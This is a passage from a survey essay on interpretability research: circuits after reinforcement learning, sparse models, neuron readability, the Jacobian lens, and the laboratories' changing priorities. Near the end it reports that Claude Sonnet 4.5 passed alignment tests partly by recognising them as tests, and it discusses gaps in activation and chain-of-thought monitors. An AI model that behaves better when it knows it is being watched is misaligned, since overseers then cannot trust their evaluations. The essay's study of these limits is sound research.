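For models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrid needed a vector on only about 5–12% of tokens. Choosing the category at random reduced the recovery to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did alone. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, and that distillation adds new ones.

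But the hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model, which reads every token, and on a small network trained on that model's choices, which sets the strength of each push. A large part of reasoning is also noticing that an argument has gone wrong and that it is time to backtrack, so "when" may cover much of the skill. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, the hybrid closed only 49 to 60% of the gap on the two harder maths tests. The low figure for distilled models could also come from limits in how the vectors were learned, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, the contrast between two models with the same base is good evidence that reinforcement learning reuses more of what the base model already had than distillation does.

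Even simpler interventions can bring out reasoning in a base model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing just the first two tokens of the answer could bring a base model close to its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 grade-school maths problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning. When given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once.

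With sixty-four tries, however, a model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The base model may have had the parts of a solution without being able to combine them reliably. The same study also found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning itself.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model new strategies. The researchers pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The model learned to solve new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. The researchers found the same when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits.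 Within 16 attempts, the trained model could find valid shortcuts that the original rarely found in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a type of problem that training had never required the model to solve.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Abdulsalam and colleagues describe the new strategies as built from weak ingredients in the pretrained model, and the strategies emerged only if pretraining had organised those ingredients suitably. A strategy can be new even if the model could already perform each step, so whether it counts as a new circuit depends on whether one is mapping the individual steps or the connections between them.

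Most of this evidence concerns what models write, and few studies compare the circuits directly. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) mapped circuits before and after training for reasoning and looked for attention heads that appeared only afterwards. It then switched off 5 to 10 of these heads at a time to see whether reasoning got worse. But repeated searches on an unchanged model can return quite different circuits, as they did for GPT-2 small, so a head missing from the earlier map may have been in the circuit all along. Running the search twice on the base model would show how many "new" heads appear without reasoning training.

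*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) followed models through reinforcement learning on noughts and crosses. Training changed which features dominated the middle layers but neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts. The models also came to rely more on cues in the prompt. This suggests that training reuses what a model already has, though the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the game is easy to analyse completely.

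### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

If later training mostly reuses what pretraining built, the quality of those parts matters a great deal. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that it is often poor, and propose that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. Fractured means that a network stores one idea, such as how to add, in disconnected pieces that it uses in different contexts. Entangled means that these pieces are mixed up with unrelated functions, so changing a piece also disturbs those functions.

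The researchers call the pieces redundant, but, like the two adders that Csordás and colleagues found, they can't necessarily stand in for each other.

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, and each neuron's activity can be drawn as a picture in the same way. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program made new ones by altering the networks behind them.

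Kumar and colleagues took an evolved network from Picbreeder that draws a skull and used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull. The pictures look identical, but the networks represent them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the layers, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetrical only at the final output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

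One objection is that the trained network might look orderly if its features were directions across many neurons. The researchers responded reasonably by checking the main directions of variation and also changing the weights in random directions, and the network still looked disordered.

The comparison is a bigger problem. Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing pictures whose descendants looked interesting, which favours networks whose pictures change in sensible ways when their weights change, and the weight test rewards the same property. The other network was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so it could reach a perfect score without learning that skulls are symmetrical. A language model can't memorise all of its training text and benefits more from learning general rules. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many skulls to see whether it learns the symmetry.

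Later work shows that gradient descent doesn't have to produce such disorder. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained what was left. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed much clearer symmetry. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not have this effect. The effect also appeared only at certain depths, which differed from picture to picture. So some of the disorder in the larger networks may have been duplication that hid a simpler structure.

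In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including two of the hypothesis's originators, trained a network alongside a second one that had to compress the first network's activations into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. They penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly became more regular, although the results varied with the starting weights. One of them also had many near-identical neurons, so a regular network can still be highly redundant.

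The same penalty helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97. Such models often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. The usual method took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems, and the best version with the penalty took 8,000. Faster learning doesn't prove there was less fracture, though, because some versions with a random, untrained compressing network also sped up learning by up to three times.

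For language models, the evidence is mostly behavioural. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered correctly three times out of three. When the objects were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They note that a later model may have learned one general method, or may just have more pieces that cover more cases.

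But a model whose errors depend on the wording could have one adder that sometimes receives the wrong input, rather than two adders. The researchers also cite the bag of heuristics in arithmetic, where many rules contribute to the *same* sum. Fracture would instead require separate machinery for sums about pencils and sums about chickens. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is evidence against such separation, because the model used the same lookup-table feature for written sums and for predicting the year of a journal volume.

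Evidence from newer models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's instruction-following fell by 18.3% after prompt changes that preserved meaning. They also cite several studies that found smooth, regular arrangements of features for counting, colours and days of the week. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics cleanly and thinly covered ones in fragments. The loss of consistency between examples during OLMo-2-1B's pretraining may not indicate growing fracture, because the model's early answers were often guesses. Tracing addition in many unrelated contexts, including rare ones, would test the hypothesis much more directly than collecting errors.

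### Building in simpler circuits

Mixture-of-experts models have some separation built into their architecture. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this separation might keep unrelated functions apart, or it might force several experts to learn the same principle independently.

Training can make experts specialise, as it did in the EMO model. But EMO's training grouped tokens by document, which encourages experts to specialise by kind of text. An expert that is useful for maths documents might handle the notation, the vocabulary or the reasoning, so its usefulness doesn't show that logic and arithmetic have separate experts.

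Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI imposed a much stricter constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

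Researchers tested sparse and ordinary models on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was held at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing the small circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

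The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP block detect an opening quotation mark and its kind. An attention head in a later layer finds that mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. Tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string is more demanding, and the circuit for it takes two steps. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates its value, and another uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

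A third circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that more text would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and the complete model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Smaller circuits can still overlap, because two tasks could both depend on the same nine connections. Sparsity also doesn't remove all duplication. In the bracket circuit, three dimensions of the residual stream carry the signal for an opening bracket, and the researchers merged some apparently redundant parts by hand. The weights left in sparse models seem easier to study, though, and in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) researchers could explain many of them one at a time.

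For a model of a given total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Adding more weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because training can select from more possible connections. But each training step still computes gradients for every weight, including the ones it then sets to zero. Gao and colleagues call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

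The researchers are also trying to explain existing models by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learning to translate between their activations, but those results are preliminary. So far, they have struggled to keep circuits this simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, while the models in most of the reasoning studies have billions.

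## Can people read the circuits?

People can now describe much of what individual parts of a language model respond to, but they can seldom follow how those parts combine to reach an answer. OpenAI's weight-sparse models are an exception, though they are small and very inefficient to train. For ordinary models, researchers measure readability by counting the parts in a circuit, testing how well a written description of a part predicts its behaviour, and estimating how much of the computation an explanation leaves out.

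A circuit can do well on one measure and badly on another. The logic circuit that Hong and colleagues found in Gemma-2-9B has only 13 attention heads, but it leaves out the MLP blocks. Nikankin and colleagues could describe 91% of the important arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B, but the model needs about 200 of them in each later layer to produce an answer. Anthropic's attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts.

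### Features from a second network

If neurons mix several features together, one remedy is to train a second network to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $h$ and rewrites it as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $f$ usually has many more entries than $h$, and each entry is the strength of one feature. Training minimises

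$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. Transcoders are more useful for tracing circuits because they can replace a step of the model's computation, whereas autoencoders describe the model's state at one point. Anthropic built its replacement model from a version of the transcoder that spans several layers.

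Neither network reproduces its target exactly, and it is hard to know how much the missing part matters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that lowered the error at a given level of sparsity. But Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they couldn't tell what a lower error meant if it was still above zero, or how low would be low enough.

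They learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few of these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't. Results on making models forget things were also poor.

The features researchers find also depend on how many they let the autoencoder learn. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reports a feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. When the researchers trained a larger autoencoder on the same small model, three narrower base64 features replaced it. This is called feature splitting. It makes overlap between circuits hard to interpret, because two tasks that share a broad feature could each use a different narrow one. Their measured overlap on that feature would then fall from 1 to 0, even though the model hadn't changed.

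### Back to neurons

Neurons avoid both problems, since they are already in the model and their number is fixed. Researchers had mostly given up on them as units of analysis because so few seemed to make sense. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* cites two results from 2023. On Anthropic's scale of 0 to 14, the median neuron in a small model scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

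Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that circuits built from neurons can be about as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. Around 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject, though that is still a lot to read for a choice between "is" and "are". In questions that go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons handled single steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

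Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability work and so has a commercial interest in the result. In this model, as in most current ones, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the block's input, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The second factor can have either sign, so a neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others.

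| What they did | Result |
|---|---|
| Removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass | Prediction loss rose by 2.9% |
| Gave a judge model a neuron's description and asked whether the neuron would fire on a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description | Recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered |
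| Wrote new text from the description | Activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens |

On average text, the strongest 7.8% of activations account for most of the combined effect. That is a small share, but in an ordinary MLP block with 30,000 neurons it would still leave about 2,300 active for every token.

The average loss may also understate the damage to reasoning. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those where both factors in the formula are negative. Their product is positive but usually small, because SiLU keeps the first factor close to zero, so a cutoff based on strength would tend to remove them. Weak activations can evidently matter to a chain of reasoning even when they hardly affect ordinary prediction.

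The 95% accuracy comes from an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge would flag about 51, but the neuron would fire on only about one of those. A harder test would be to distinguish texts on which the neuron fires from similar texts on which it doesn't.

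The simulation is a better test because it checks whether the description can do the neuron's job. The 73% is a share of the most that any such replacement could recover, so if that maximum is less than all of the damage, the description recovers less than 73% of the damage. The figure also applies to one neuron at a time. If a signal passed through five neurons in a row and each description preserved 73% of it, only about a fifth would remain ($0.73^5$). The errors might not multiply like this in real circuits, which have parallel routes and self-repair, but good descriptions of single neurons don't guarantee a good description of the circuit.

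Tigges and colleagues looked at connections, grouping the occasions on which a neuron fires by the parts of the model that drive it and the parts that use its output. Most neurons had either one group or one that mattered much more than the rest, and neurons with several groups had only a few. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Li and Subramani's finding that neurons rarely recur across examples of a task is compatible with these results, since a neuron can have one clear role that only a few examples require.

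### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to split a model's weights into pieces that each carry out one mechanism, whereas features and neurons describe the model's activity. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

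A later version from Goodfire, stochastic parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of the simplest possible pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_i$, and writes to one direction, $u_i$. Merullo and colleagues also split matrices into pieces of this form, but they fixed the directions in advance from the curvature of the loss, whereas here training chooses them. For every input, a small network estimates each piece's importance. Training then scales the less important pieces down by random amounts and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece therefore counts as unimportant only if the model can do without it and many others at the same time.

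This method addresses the min(1, A + B) problem, where testing one part at a time makes both look unimportant. If training scales A and B by random amounts between 0 and 1, their sum falls below 1 half the time and the output changes, so the method can't mark both as unimportant. It might still keep A and mark B as unimportant, however, which would hide that B could have done the same job.

The pieces add up to nearly all of the original weights, so the method leaves little unexplained at the level of the weights. It also applies to attention weights, which neuron-level analysis and transcoders leave out. But the two methods needed a lot of compute and were hard to scale, and their first papers tested them on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Those networks are much simpler than a model that can do logic puzzles. Recognising an unknown mechanism is also harder than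 recovering a known one, because someone still has to work out what each piece does.

### Were the networks clean all along?

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who also co-wrote the paper on Qwen, makes a much bolder claim than that paper does. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misdiagnosed polysemanticity, and that a network's own neurons and circuits are readable without a second network to untangle them.

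Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that supplied the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape shared by both. In a 2019 example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had interpreted this as the network storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with this store-and-recover structure.

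The retraining experiments are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of them were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as a single one for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. Under superposition, one would instead expect smaller networks to pack unrelated things into the same neurons.

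So the confusion in InceptionV1 was at least partly avoidable. The evidence on whether this is also true of language models is rougher. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one treats as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

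Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which what a neuron detects branches out during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is plausible, and observing the change during training is better than guessing at it later. But with enough imagination, one can find a link between almost any two things. The tests by Tigges and colleagues matter to the argument because testing predictions guards against this better than explanations made up afterwards.

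Even if every neuron in a network represented a single concept, there could still be superposition in the residual stream. The neurons far outnumber the residual stream's dimensions, so their outputs can't all be perpendicular to one another. Later components then have to separate the signals they need from the rest, so people may still have to untangle some signals in the connections between neurons instead of in the neurons themselves. Attention heads also have no neurons to interpret.

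Published criticism is mostly about how much follows from the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood. Hilton's figure may not conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because the two may measure different things. Work on the arithmetic heuristics in Llama3-8B showed that one can know what nearly every neuron involved in a sum responds to and still not know why the model got that sum wrong.

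Another objection concerns the texts used to test the descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a short LessWrong post, argues that the point of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. It proposes testing the descriptions on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on system prompts and on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It also suggests checking whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This is a fair request, because the prompts that matter most for safety may be the ones that activate neurons in unfamiliar ways, and an average over ordinary text would barely reflect them.

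Goodfire also has a financial stake in the dispute. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Both the essay and the paper come from Goodfire, so a test by a group with no stake in the company would be stronger evidence than another internal audit.

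### Reading the steps that a model doesn't write

People may be able to follow a model's reasoning without understanding the whole circuit. If the intermediate results appear in a recognisable form, people can read them without knowing which parts of the model computed them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) proposes a way to do this.

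Their method, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens by including an average of what the remaining layers do to a small change in the residual stream:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{readout} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a change at layer $l$ and token $t$ affects the final stream at token $t'$, which can be the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts to find what a vector tends to make the model write across contexts rather than in just one. The readout is a ranked list of words. Each word has its own direction in the stream, and the J-space consists of the vectors one can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

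When Claude Opus 4.5 processed the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 ranked first at successively deeper layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the computation depends on those depths. The model answered 49 without writing 21 or 42.

A word in the list might only reflect a computation that happens elsewhere. To test this, the researchers swapped one word's share of the stream for another's and left the rest unchanged. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-hop prompts, the answer matched the swap in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers, so "spider" wasn't just another encoding of the answer "8".

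These exchanges help with the problem Lin and colleagues raised, that a model can answer a two-hop question through a direct link instead of two lookups. If the answer changes to match the exchanged intermediate, the model must be using that intermediate. The other 30 to 46% of trials are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a direct link or may have represented the animal in a way that the exchange didn't fully change.

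The researchers also found the intermediate concepts by a method that doesn't use the lens, comparing average activations on prompts that implied different ones. They split each resulting vector into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and exchanged each part separately on 90 prompts:

| What they exchanged | Answers that followed |
|---|---|
| The words' own directions from the lens | 60% |
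| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance but for most of its effect on the answer. A sparse autoencoder that reproduced 90% of the variance could therefore, in principle, miss most of this part, while another with a larger reconstruction error could preserve it.

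Anthropic's summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing the strongest J-space directions at every token nearly eliminated multi-step reasoning. The model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries and rhyming verse got much worse, so the J-space supports more than reasoning.

The J-space readout also misses some computation. In one experiment, the model had to continue a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in the right places, so it must have tracked the length, yet no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines. An empty readout is therefore poor evidence that the model is computing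 nothing, and a monitor that reads the J-space could miss something the model does routinely.

The lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the network. In a broader test, the researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question. Of 192 answers, 76 changed to match the exchange, and 101 did when the researchers doubled its strength. Exchanges worked best for countries and worst for number words. The researchers don't know whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a form that the lens doesn't match.

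Some of these faults come from the tool itself. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. They report that it finds intermediate results more reliably. Anthropic notes that Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting language models, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

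Reading an intermediate result is different from reading the circuit that produced it. The list shows that the model reached 21 before 42, but not whether it added 4 and 17 with a lookup table, a set of dials or something else. The result may be enough for many purposes, such as detecting that a model has classified its input as a likely test.

### What the laboratories decided

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on tasks with a clear outcome. Nanda and colleagues write that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, though they don't rule out success with more time and investment. Robert Wiblin called the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" in his written introduction to an interview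 with Nanda.

Their leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had behaved perfectly on existing alignment tests, partly because it often recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The researchers needed only one roughly correct direction and a way to check that removing it made a difference, not a circuit.

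One commenter disagreed with the post's reasoning, arguing that nobody could have planned the most important scientific discoveries around their uses, and that a field which works only on problems with a visible benefit may never reach a deep theory. The post partly addresses this objection by also recommending exploratory research, as long as researchers test themselves against something concrete along the way.

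Anthropic followed a year later. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

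These decisions are judgements about which work is worth the effort, and they don't refute Cammarata. DeepMind's came almost a year before the essay. Anthropic's came about three weeks after the paper on Qwen, but Lindsey gives the urgency of current safety work as a main reason, which would hold even if every neuron were readable. The team has also found it easier to translate a model's internal activity into text than to explain its mechanisms completely. Anthropic does this with natural language autoencoders, for example, by training Claude to turn its own activations into readable prose. The company already bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, although Lindsey doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
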